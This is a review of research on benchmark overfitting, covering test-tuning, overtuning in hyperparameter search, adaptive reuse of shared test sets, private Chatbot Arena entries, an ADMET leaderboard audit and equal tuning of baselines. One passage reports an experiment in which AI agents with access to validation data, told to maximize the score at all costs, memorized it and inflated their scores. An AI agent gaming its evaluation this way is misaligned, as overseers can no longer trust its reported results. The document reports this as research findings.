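That comparison somewhat understates the effect of test-tuning, because averaging over repeated runs reduces noise but not bias. Over 30 runs, the noise on RTE falls from 2.26 points to about 0.4, while the gap is still 1.80. The standard deviation also includes variation from the choice of data split, but competitors on a public benchmark all use the same split. Still, the result means that nobody can detect test-tuning from a single score.

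The gain from choosing models by test score disappeared on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 photographs that other researchers collected to imitate CIFAR-10. On this set, the models chosen by validation score averaged 86.16% accuracy and those chosen by test score averaged 86.12%. The random seed accounted for 16% to 28% of the measured influence of the hyperparameters on the gap, depending on the benchmark, and the learning rate accounted for somewhat more, so the gain did not come mainly from lucky seeds.

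#### Rankings when one team peeks and when all do

Fregonara and colleagues then ranked the eight networks on each benchmark by their average scores. They test-tuned one network at a time and left its rivals with their validation-tuned scores. In 18 of 40 cases the test-tuned network rose at least one place. On MNIST-1D, RTE and MRPC, this could put a network that was not the best in first place. The same mismatch occurs whenever a paper compares its own validation-tuned model with a published test-tuned one, or the reverse. Fregonara and colleagues also cite a recent audit of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body, in which a single model deliberately tuned on the test data reached the top ranks.

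Tuning every network on the test data barely changed the ranking. Only two pairs of adjacent networks swapped places, one on MRPC and one on CoLA. The networks in those pairs differed by 0.30 and 0.14 points, far less than the noise. The top network stayed the same on every benchmark.

This is reassuring, with some qualifications. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for tuning to reorder them much, so that benchmark is weak evidence either way, as Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge. On RTE, the weakest network gained 2.81 points from test-tuning and the strongest 1.26, so a weak method could look closer to the leader than it is. The rankings are also based on averages of 30 runs. Within a single run, test-tuning every network reversed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs of networks on average, depending on the benchmark. Two validation-tuned runs disagreed on more pairs, between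 2.5 and 7.2, so variation between runs is a bigger problem than test-tuning for a paper with one run per model.

Cawley and Talbot found a bias that favoured one classifier, but this doesn't contradict Fregonara and colleagues' result, because they studied a different shortcut and classifiers whose tuning methods differed considerably. Fregonara and colleagues gave every network the same number of random trials. Random search is also a mild form of peeking, since no trial uses the test scores of earlier ones. Automatic methods that do use them, or a person who adjusts settings by hand after each test score, could produce larger gaps. Thirty trials is also a small number. Fregonara and colleagues reran one MNIST-1D network with 100 trials and test sets of 10,000 examples, and the gap remained small compared with the noise, but that is one network on one easy task. They tested only images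 and text, and no regression tasks, where other researchers suspect the problem is worse.

They do not recommend test-tuning, but they advise researchers who do it to say so, so that readers can compare the results with other test-tuned results. That seems reasonable for old benchmarks whose published scores nobody can redo. For a new study there seems to be little reason to tune on the test set, since setting aside part of the training data for validation takes little effort and avoids the problem.

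### An honest validation set can be overfitted too

A team that keeps the test set out of tuning can still overfit its validation set. The validation set is also a finite sample, and a long search may find a configuration that suits that sample but does worse on other data. The final test score is still unbiased, but the team ends up with a worse model than it could have had.

Cawley and Talbot's classic demonstration used 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each, generated from a known formula so that they could compute the true error exactly. They tuned a classifier step by step to reduce its cross-validated error. The cross-validated error fell for all 100 steps, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 and then slowly rose.

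They then looked for the same effect in real data, with two versions of one classifier. The simple version has a single scale hyperparameter for all the input features, and the flexible version has a separate one for each feature. Since the flexible version can copy the simple one by making all its scales equal, its best possible setting is at least as good. Yet the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the 13 datasets, and the flexible one was clearly better on only one. On a heart disease dataset with 170 training examples, the simple version had an error rate of 16.7% and the flexible one 22.8%, although the flexible one had the better cross-validated score. A comparison of the two on these datasets would largely reflect how much noisy tuning harms each one.

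They concluded that a score can be biased and still be good for tuning, because an error shared by all configurations does not change which one ranks first. If the score is right on average but varies a lot from sample to sample, the search will often choose a configuration that scored well by chance. A larger validation set reduces this variation. When they increased theirs from 64 to 256 examples, the chosen hyperparameters clustered much more tightly around the true optimum.

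#### Measuring overtuning

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, turned this into something researchers can measure. At any point in a search, one configuration leads, meaning that it has the best validation score so far. As the search goes on, new leaders replace old ones. Overtuning is the true error of the current leader minus the lowest true error of any leader up to that point:

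overtuning = error(current leader) − min over all leaders so far of error(leader).

Schneider and colleagues take the test error of the configuration a search chose and subtract the lowest test error of any configuration that ranked first during the search. If the difference is above zero, the search replaced a better configuration with one that scored better only on the validation data. To compare searches on different tasks, they divide the difference by the search's largest improvement, which is the test error of the first configuration minus that same lowest error.

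Suppose the first configuration has an error of 20%, a later leader reaches 15%, and the final leader has 16%. Overtuning is 1 percentage point and relative overtuning is 1/5, or 0.2, meaning that a fifth of the improvement was lost. If the final leader had an error of 21%, relative overtuning would be 6/5, or 1.2, and the team would have done better to keep the first configuration. Schneider and colleagues call values above 1 severe.

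Overtuning is different from the gap between the top-ranked configuration's validation and test errors. That gap appears in almost every search, and it does not matter for choosing a configuration as long as validation error ranks the configurations correctly.

They measured relative overtuning in seven public collections of tuning results, in which other researchers had recorded both validation and test scores for every configuration. About 60% of searches showed no overtuning. Relative overtuning was below 0.1 in 70% of searches and severe in about 10%. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the searches showed some and more than 15% showed severe overtuning.

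These shares leave out the 38.5% of searches in which no leader improved on the first configuration by more than 0.001 (0.1 percentage points of accuracy), because dividing by so small an improvement gives meaningless ratios. Leaving them out may understate the problem, since a search that never found anything better than its starting point can still finish on something worse.

More recent evidence also suggests that overfitting during tuning is usually mild. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) compares several search methods over 200 trials. Validation and test results improved together, and no method overfitted enough to need stopping early.

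#### What reduces it

To find out what drives overtuning, Schneider and colleagues looked more closely at one of the seven collections, which holds 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each. The searches cover ten two-class tasks, with 500 to 5,000 examples for training and validation. Longer searches were more likely to show overtuning, though the effect levelled off. Flexible methods were more prone to it than simple ones. The odds of any overtuning were about five times as high for CatBoost, a form of gradient-boosted trees, as for a simple linear method. This agrees with what Cawley and Talbot saw in their two versions of one classifier.

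The table converts the coefficients of their statistical models into percentages. The size column covers only the cases in which some overtuning occurred.

| Change to the search | Odds of any overtuning | Typical size of relative overtuning |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | −47% | −34% |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of one validation set | −25% | −27% |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | −38% | −39% |
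| HEBO (a Bayesian optimizer) instead of random search | +9% | −26% |
| SMAC3 (another Bayesian optimizer) instead of random search | +21% | −23% |
| A new data split for each configuration, all settings | +4% | +5% |
| A new data split for each configuration, one validation set, ranking metric | −23% | −24% |

More data is the best remedy for overtuning, but most people who overtune do so because they have no more. For them, repeated cross-validation is the most useful remedy. It takes 25 training runs per configuration, compared with one for a single validation set, so it is practical for small models but impractical for large networks. Averaging each configuration's scores over five random validation sets worked about as well as five-fold cross-validation and took the same number of runs.

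Bayesian optimization uses the scores so far to predict which configuration to try next. At least some overtuning was slightly more common with it than with random search, but the amount was smaller, perhaps because the method's internal model smooths out some of the noise. Of the two Bayesian optimizers, only HEBO found configurations that were significantly better on test data than those of random search.

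Stopping the search once further gains look smaller than the noise is an old idea that Cawley and Talbot also suggested. Schneider and colleagues tried one such rule with HEBO and five-fold cross-validation. It cut the typical size of relative overtuning by about 24%, which they consider a modest gain because overtuning was already mild in that setting. A rule that stops too soon can miss a better configuration.

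*Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) found that changing the data split for every configuration often helps, most of all when each configuration gets only one validation set. With a fixed split, the whole search can drift towards whatever suits that one sample. The drawback is that configurations are no longer scored on the same examples, which is usually advised so that they share the same luck. Schneider and colleagues found that reshuffling helped in searches that used a single validation set and ROC AUC, a metric for how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones, but made results slightly worse when they looked at all settings together. It is an easy fix for that one situation, and people who already use cross-validation have little reason to adopt it.

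Another remedy is to hold back a third set of data and use it only for the final choice among the best candidates. Schneider and colleagues cite a study of 118 datasets in which this made the final models worse, because it left less data for the search. The trade-off is better when data is plentiful. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in an AI agent that enters past data science competitions, where such agents may try solutions for days. In tests of an earlier agent, submitting the solution with the best test score instead of the best validation score would have raised the share of runs winning a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

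Hambardzumyan and colleagues split the labelled data once, giving the agent 80% for training. They used one tenth to guide the search and another tenth, kept out of the search, to choose the final solution. The agent never saw the labels in either tenth and could not report its own scores. Under these rules, its average standing in the competitions rose from the 81.5th percentile after 24 hours to the 83.1st after 72, where earlier agents had levelled off or got worse. They conclude that most of what others had called overfitting was noise in the evaluation, such as random splits that changed from one solution to the next, and not agents memorizing the validation data. Agents can memorize that data if they have access to it, though. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents had access to the validation data and were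 told to maximize the score at all costs. Of the 102 saved models, 38 scored more than 10% better on that data than on fresh data.

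## When a whole field reuses one benchmark

A field can overfit a shared test set even if every team keeps the test data out of its own tuning. Suppose a thousand teams each choose a model on validation data, score it once on the official CIFAR-10 test set and publish the result. The next thousand teams read those scores, copy the designs that did best and add changes of their own. No team has tuned on the test set, but after a few rounds the field has in effect run a long search on the same 10,000 images. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, because later models depend on earlier scores from the same data.

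### The worst case

If researchers fix all their models before anyone sees a test score, a large test set can judge a great many of them. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound. With k models and n test examples, the chance that any measured accuracy is off by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n).

With 10,000 test examples, there is a 95% probability that the scores of 100 models are all within 2.0 points of their true values. For 10,000 models the margin is only 2.5 points, because it grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models.

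The bound no longer holds once researchers use earlier scores to build later models. Published scores can then be wrong by an amount of order √(k/n). A simplified version of an attack that Blum and Hardt studied shows how. Take a test of n = 10,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. An attacker who knows nothing about the subject submits k lists of random answers, and each scores 50%, give or take half a point. The attacker reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, so that every list is right at least half the time, then submits one last list that gives the lists' majority answer to each question.

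Each list now has an average advantage of only about 0.4/√n, but the majority vote combines these advantages. As long as k is much smaller than n, the final list beats 50% by about √(k/n)/π.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | Majority vote on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

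The second column is the ordinary winner's curse, calculated from the expected maximum. The third column shows how much larger the error can be after a single adaptive step. If organizers publish exact scores, the test set must grow in proportion to k to keep this error down. Better methods of reporting scores reduce the required size to order √k. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) contrasts this with the order log k that is enough when nobody adapts.

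### Publishing less

Every published score reveals a little about the hidden answers, so organizers can protect a test set by publishing less. In 2015 Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout", a procedure that compares a model's training score with its score on held-out data. If the two are close, the researcher gets back the training score and learns only that the model has not overfitted. If they differ by more than a set threshold, the researcher gets the held-out score with random noise added. Only the noisy scores reveal much about the held-out data, so researchers who rarely overfit can use the procedure a very large number of times.

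Competition hosts usually receive only a list of predictions for the test examples, with no training score to compare. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for them. The host chooses a step size, say one percentage point, and treats each entry as follows:

1. Compute the entry's score privately.
2. If it beats the best published score by more than the step, publish it, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

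The attacker with 1,000 random lists would learn very little from this leaderboard. Nearly all the lists score within a point of 50%, so after the first few the attacker would see the same number every time.

The proof limits how much an entrant can learn from the leaderboard. With a one-point step, the leaderboard can show at most about 100 improvements, which restricts the number of different histories it can produce and therefore the number of models any strategy could reach. The bound for fixed models then applies to all of these models at once. The resulting error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which has no √k factor. Even for models fixed in advance, no method can do better than order (log k/n)^(1/2).

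Bertran and colleagues give a numerical example using a stricter version that reveals only whether an entry set a new record. After 50 entries with seven records, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers up to the seventh record. The bound depends on that number only through its logarithm. With 5,000 validation examples, the margin is 2.4 points for the first record and 4.7 for the seventh.

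The restriction seems to do entrants little harm. Blum and Hardt replayed the entries from a real competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, and the Ladder's ranking did not differ significantly from Kaggle's own. Bertran and colleagues told AI research agents only whether they had set a new record, and on all eight datasets the agents' models did as well on fresh data as those of agents that saw full scores.

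### New test sets for old benchmarks

Most benchmarks have no such protection, so the theory predicts trouble for the most popular ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked for it in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers had reused for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, using the same image sources and labelling instructions, and collected 2,000 photographs for CIFAR-10 (the CIFAR-10.1 set that Fregonara and colleagues later used) and 10,000 for ImageNet. They then scored published models from the previous decade on both the old and new sets.

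| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
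| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model lost accuracy on the new test sets, between 3 and 15 points on CIFAR-10 and between 11 and 14 on ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes of the loss: sampling error in the new set, overfitting to the old set, and a difference between the two sets of photographs. Sampling error is too small to explain the loss, since 10,000 photographs give a margin of about one point.

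Recht and colleagues compared early models with late ones to separate the other two possible causes. Researchers had tuned the later models on the same test set for longer, so if overfitting caused the losses, the later models should have lost more accuracy, but they lost less. On CIFAR-10 the new accuracy was close to 1.69 × the old accuracy − 72.7, so a model with 90% on the old set gets about 79.4% on the new one, and a model with 95% gets about 87.9%. On ImageNet the slope was 1.11, so more accurate models lost less there too. The team could also recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate photographs, so slightly harder photographs are the likelier cause.

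This argument does not rule out overfitting that inflated every model's score equally, though such overfitting would not change the ranking. The new test sets are also too small to rank models with similar scores. PNASNet and NASNet swapped ranks on the new ImageNet set, but their original scores were only 0.4 points apart.

Kaggle provides a cleaner test. The host splits one test set into two parts, using one for a public ranking during the contest and the other only once, for the final ranking. Both parts come from the same source, so a difference in difficulty can't explain a gap between them. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the two rankings in over one hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. However, unlike research benchmarks with public test sets, Kaggle limits how often people can submit and gives them a reason not to chase the public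 score, because the final ranking uses other data.

### Why ordinary research overfits so little

Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers behave like the Ladder without meaning to. If they adopt a new idea only when it clearly beats the previous best, small chance differences between scores don't affect what they do next.

Mania and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2019, that the models people build are very similar. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate on 10,000 photographs. If their mistakes are unrelated, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.42 points. If one model is right and the other wrong on only 4% of the photographs, the standard error is 0.20 points. Trying a thousand similar models is therefore a much smaller search than trying a thousand unrelated ones, for the same reason that shared errors reduce the winner's curse.

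In the same year Feldman and colleagues pointed to the number of classes. The attack with random lists works well on yes-or-no questions because learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a random guess is nearly always wrong, and learning that it is wrong rules out only one class.

Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that winning recipes are short. An AI agent searched for good models while seeing validation scores. A second agent summarized each winning recipe in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a third rebuilt the model from only that summary and the training data. The rebuilt model came within 5% of the original's performance in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short can specify a network design and a learning rate, but not much detail about thousands of validation examples.

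Bertran and colleagues ran the reverse test with the agents that had the validation data and had been told to maximize the score by any means. Rebuilding the models from a summary, this time of up to 128 tokens, failed for all 38 of the overfitted models and for only 6 of the other 64. The main doubt is that a language model may have seen some of the validation data before the experiment, which they say they can't fully rule out.

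### Rankings as the scientific product

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who worked on several of these studies, concludes from them in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) that a benchmark's scientific product is its ranking of models, and that the scores matter much less. ImageNet fits this view. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% when it was tested on new photographs that researchers had carefully tried to match to the originals, but the old ranking would still have led a researcher to a good network. Hardt is also critical of benchmarks, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

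On this view, anyone who repeats a study on new data should expect a lower score, which does not count against the original paper if the order of the methods holds. But users can't learn from a ranking how accurate a model will be in their own work, and they can learn little from it about methods that are nearly tied. Many papers report gains about as small as the gap between PNASNet and NASNet.

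### Private entries on Chatbot Arena

Rankings are also unreliable when only some competitors can test many model variants on the benchmark and pick the best. Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by votes. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns the wins and losses into a score for each language model.

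Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that the site let some companies privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, in the run-up to Meta's Llama 4 release. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks. The study found none from academic laboratories.

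The same small model, entered twice under different names to measure the effect of chance, scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

The scores of the identical copies had 95% margins of about 21 points, so their standard deviation was about 11. If all 27 of Meta's versions had been equally good, the best would have scored about 22 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues' own simulation gives larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from 10 in another. Both figures must include real differences between versions as well as luck.

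The luck matters less if the site keeps collecting votes after release and the new votes outweigh the old. The rest of the advantage remains, because a company that tries 27 versions on Arena's visitors can release the one they like best, while a competitor with one entry has to guess. Companies with more entries also see more of the visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that imitates Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

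LMArena, which runs the site, rejected the charge of unfairness, saying that a company is not favoured just because it submits more tests than another. That is a fair answer only if every company knows it may do the same. Most of the researchers behind the paper worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say that Cohere had entered no private versions before their experiments. They asked the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many private versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

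### Benchmarks with many scores

Chatbot Arena has one main ranking, but many language-model benchmarks report a separate score for each of several tasks, and users weigh the tasks differently. Allouah and Duchi argue that this undermines the idea that researchers behave like the Ladder. For example, suppose three models have error rates on two tasks of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. Each model is the best under some weighting, so each is a record for some users, and the leaderboard reveals information each time. They prove that if the number of tasks is fixed, the required test set size grows only with log k. If the number of tasks is a large enough multiple of log k, the required size grows with √k, as in the worst case.

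They then attacked four real benchmarks, each with five to ten tasks. Their entries were "routers", rules that send each question to one of two existing models at random. After 2,048 or 32,768 entries, depending on the benchmark, they combined the promising ones by majority vote into a final router. In one version, the attacker saw an entry's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's score on each task unless an earlier entry had scored at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

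The final router ranked first on the reused questions in 48.5% of trials with overall records and 95.2% with task scores, but it never ranked first on fresh questions. Requiring a minimum margin for each new record, as the Ladder does, lowered these rates, to 8.4% and 66.8% with a half-point margin on one of the benchmarks. These were deliberate attacks with thousands of entries, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development does anything similar.

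### Test-tuning on the drug leaderboards

The Therapeutics Data Commons, a public collection of datasets, runs 22 leaderboards for ADMET: how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug, and how toxic the drug is. Each leaderboard has a fixed test set that anyone can download with its answers. In *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting* (2026), Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues, most of whom work at the drug-discovery company Receptor.AI, built gradient-boosted trees in two ways. For one version, they followed proper practice and chose the input features and hyperparameters by cross-validation on the training data, while for the other they made the same choices using the test data.

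| Leaderboard | Honest score | Test-tuned score | Honest rank | Test-tuned rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes mutations (AUROC) | 0.842 | 0.872 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearance by liver microsomes (rank correlation) | 0.554 | 0.631 | 14 | 1 |
| Liver injury (AUROC) | 0.860 | 0.942 | 16 | 2 |
| Passage through gut cells (mean error, lower is better) | 0.288 | 0.269 | 7 | 2 |
| Oral bioavailability (AUROC) | 0.674 | 0.715 | 21 | 21 |
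| Distribution in the body (rank correlation) | 0.495 | 0.491 | 11 | 13 |

The test-tuned version reached the top three on 10 of the 22 leaderboards, and the version not tuned on test data did so on 2. Test-tuning raised the rank on 15 leaderboards, left it unchanged on 6 and lowered it on 1.

Two of the leading entries, both by the same author, had already done something similar by accident. They used a function that divided the whole dataset again at random before tuning, which put test molecules in the validation sets. After Koleiev and colleagues corrected this, one entry fell from first place to third and the other from second to eighth.

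The leaderboards are still somewhat informative. MapLight, which uses the same input features for all 22 tasks, ranked in the top three on 17 of them, more often than the test-tuned model, so its lead probably reflects real quality. *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (2026) takes the audit as a reason to check which conclusions about these datasets still hold when researchers evaluate the models differently.

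### When reuse does damage

The number of test examples explains part of the difference between these cases. Recht and colleagues studied benchmarks with 10,000 or more, and the agents in Bertran and colleagues' study had at least 5,000 validation examples. Many ADMET datasets are small. The gaps between competing models matter just as much. ImageNet accuracies ranged from 21% to 83%, so tuning could not plausibly have put AlexNet ahead of ResNet-152. The leading ADMET models are often so close together that a small gain moves a model up several places.

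Bias from adapting to a benchmark also changes rankings much less when all the competitors share it than when only some do. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, nearly everyone built on the same published scores. Fregonara and colleagues likewise found that tuning on the test set hardly changed the ranking when every network received it. On the ADMET leaderboards, however, one model was tuned on the test answers while most of its rivals were not, and on Chatbot Arena a few companies had many private tries.

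How the search uses the test scores also matters. Koleiev and colleagues used them to choose each step, which is closer to the attacks than Fregonara and colleagues' random search. Software agents can take thousands of such steps cheaply, but in Bertran and colleagues' experiments the agents overfitted only when they had both the validation data and instructions to exploit it.

The reassuring studies of image benchmarks and Kaggle contests date from 2019 and mostly concern rankings by a single score. It is uncertain whether their findings carry over to today's language-model benchmarks. Allouah and Duchi point out that answering this would require tracing which comparisons guided the development of later models, then checking whether the gains hold on fresh questions.

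## Giving every method the same tuning effort

On Chatbot Arena, a few companies could try many more models than their rivals. The same imbalance can arise between methods in a single paper, even when its authors keep the test set out of their tuning. In the earlier example, the true accuracy of configurations has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Suppose a new method and its baseline both have this same distribution of true accuracy, but the new method gets 100 trials and the baseline gets 5. On the test set, the best of 100 should score 2.24 points above an average trial and the best of 5 only 1.04 points above, so the new method wins by 1.2 points on average.

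An untouched test set removes the winner's curse but does not correct this error, because the new model really is 1.2 points better. An equally long search would have found an equally good model with the baseline, so the claim about the method is false. To find out whether a gain comes from the method, someone has to tune the baseline with the same tuning budget and see whether the gap closes.

### Old methods, tuned again

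Several groups did this between 2017 and 2020. One of the most thorough studies, which Herrmann and colleagues cite, is *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017). It compared the LSTM with two designs from 2016, the recurrent highway network and a network found by automated search (NAS). All three had the same number of weights and nearly the same regularization, and an automatic tuner set six or seven hyperparameters for each. The tuner ran about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs.

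The table shows test results on Penn Treebank, a small standard text collection, for networks with 24 to 28 million weights. The score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Network | Earlier published score | Score after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. Retraining with new seeds changed perplexity by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues treat a gap of 1.0 as a robust difference, so the LSTM's lead over NAS is real but small. The lead was larger on a second text collection, Wikitext-2. On a third, where the networks predicted single characters, the three performed almost equally well. Melis and colleagues can't rule out that their set-up favoured the LSTM, but they think it more likely that the inventors of the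 highway network had tuned it more than anyone had tuned the LSTM. They call this nearly unavoidable when people develop a new model.

They also found that tuned settings do not transfer well between datasets. Earlier papers had taken settings tuned on Penn Treebank and reused them on Wikitext-2. With those settings, a one-layer LSTM had a perplexity of 76.3 on Wikitext-2, compared with 65.9 after tuning on that dataset. The difference is larger than the LSTM's lead over either rival.

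*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven variants of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images while another tries to spot the fakes. The variants differed in their training objective, but all had the same architecture and received the same tuning effort, by random search on four image datasets. Repeating the experiments would take nearly seven years on a single graphics processor. With enough tuning and restarts, most variants reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a version from the original GAN paper.

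In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) examined neural recommendation methods that leading conferences had published between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce 12 of them, and conceptually simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, could outperform 11 of those 12. According to Gundersen and colleagues, such weak comparisons persist because deep learning researchers often compare their methods only with other deep learning methods, and later researchers reuse the same experimental design with the same poor baselines.

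Metric learning trains networks to place similar images close together. Papers in the field often claimed to more than double the accuracy of ten-year-old methods. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave and colleagues found that the real improvement was marginal at best.

These groups may have picked fields where they already suspected trouble, so we can't estimate from their results how common the problem is, but the results do show that it can persist for years in a field with many active researchers.

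More recent work suggests that new methods may also have had too little effort in some comparisons. Survival analysis predicts the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure. Earlier comparisons had concluded that no modern method consistently beats the Cox model, a linear method from 1972. Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026), in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, point out that most of these comparisons left out deep learning or treated it carelessly, and that one included three deep learning methods without tuning them.

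Dening and colleagues compared ten methods under one protocol on 49 datasets, with a grid search for every method with hyperparameters to tune and a limit of 15 hours per experiment. DeepHit, a neural method, ranked near the bottom on datasets with fewer than 5,000 records and first on the larger ones. The researchers still recommend a regularized Cox model as the default for small and medium datasets, so the old conclusion was partly right but too broad.

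The same study found that using the same tuning rule for every method can still favor some of them. Most researchers in this field choose hyperparameters by how well a model ranks patients by risk. When Dening and colleagues instead chose them by the error in the predicted survival probabilities, that error fell by 0.083 for XGBoost, a form of gradient-boosted trees, but by only 0.002 for the regularized Cox model. XGBoost ranked patients no worse than before. Comparing the two methods' predicted probabilities after the usual tuning would therefore underrate XGBoost, even though both were tuned by the same rule.

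### What to hold equal

Gundersen and colleagues define a fair comparison as one that gives every model the same resources, such as tuning and computing budget, and avoids poor baselines. This definition does not settle how to measure the resources.

The number of trials is the easiest measure of tuning effort, and it does not depend on hardware. But one trial of a large network can take as much computation as many trials of a small one. Computing time better reflects the resources users need, but it depends on the machine and the software. Dening and colleagues ran everything on ordinary CPUs, which they acknowledge put deep learning at a disadvantage. Between 48 and 56 of the 490 pairings of method and dataset failed, depending on the tuning criterion, many because they ran out of time or memory.

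Human effort is the hardest part of tuning to equalize. Authors who have worked on a method for a year know which learning rates suit it, and a count of trials leaves out that experience. Tuning every method with automatic search helps, but someone still has to choose which values to search.

#### Who chooses the search space

A range of hyperparameter values that suits one method can handicap another, so in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) recommend a separate search space for each method. They chose theirs by running a broad search, narrowing it, and checking that the best values were not near the edges. They admit that the effort this took is hard to quantify, because experience shaped their first guesses.

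Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, object that choosing a search space for each dataset uses knowledge that a user with a new problem won't have. They want the inventor of a method to publish a probability distribution for each hyperparameter, from which anyone can draw trials on any task. The search space then becomes part of the method, so it is fair for a bad space to lower the method's score. This seems the better rule for judging how useful a method is. But most existing methods come without such distributions, so someone other than the inventor has to supply them.

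#### Copying old numbers

Authors often save computing by copying the baseline's score from an earlier paper. Gundersen and colleagues list this among the ways to make a gain look larger than it is. In 2017, a paper that copied the LSTM's published score of 69.0 could have reported a gain of almost ten points for a network that a well-tuned LSTM would beat.

If nobody inflated a baseline's published score, the baseline can do at least that well. A score copied from an earlier paper is therefore decent evidence that a new method is worse when it loses, but weak evidence that it is better when it wins. Copying is easiest to defend when the earlier authors used the same data split and metric and a similar tuning budget. Otherwise, researchers need to retune the baseline or say that they lacked the resources to do so.

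### Rankings that change with the search

The best evidence on search spaces comes from optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Momentum adds a share of the previous step to each new one. Adam also divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient (the slope of the error with respect to that weight). Roughly, its step is

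α · m / (√v + ε),

where α is the learning rate, m is an average of recent gradients and v is an average of their squares. The constant ε is usually 0.00000001 and is there to prevent division by zero, so most researchers never tune it.

When ε is much larger than √v, however, the denominator is almost constant and the step is approximately (α/ε) · m, which is momentum with a learning rate proportional to α/ε. Adam can therefore approximate momentum, and momentum is plain SGD when its extra setting is zero. Choi and colleagues conclude that with enough tuning, Adam should never do worse than momentum, nor momentum worse than SGD. Earlier studies had found otherwise, so Choi and colleagues repeated parts of two of them and then widened the hyperparameter search.

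| Task | Learning rate only | More hyperparameters tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Image network (VGG-16) on CIFAR-10 | Adam worse than SGD and momentum | All nearly equal |
| Image network on CIFAR-100 | Adam worse than momentum | Adam best, then momentum, then SGD |
| LSTM trained on *War and Peace* | SGD slightly ahead of both | Adam best, then momentum, then SGD |

The best value of ε varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks. On ImageNet, a close variant of Adam did best with ε = 9,475, so a search that held ε at its default would have been far from the best configuration.

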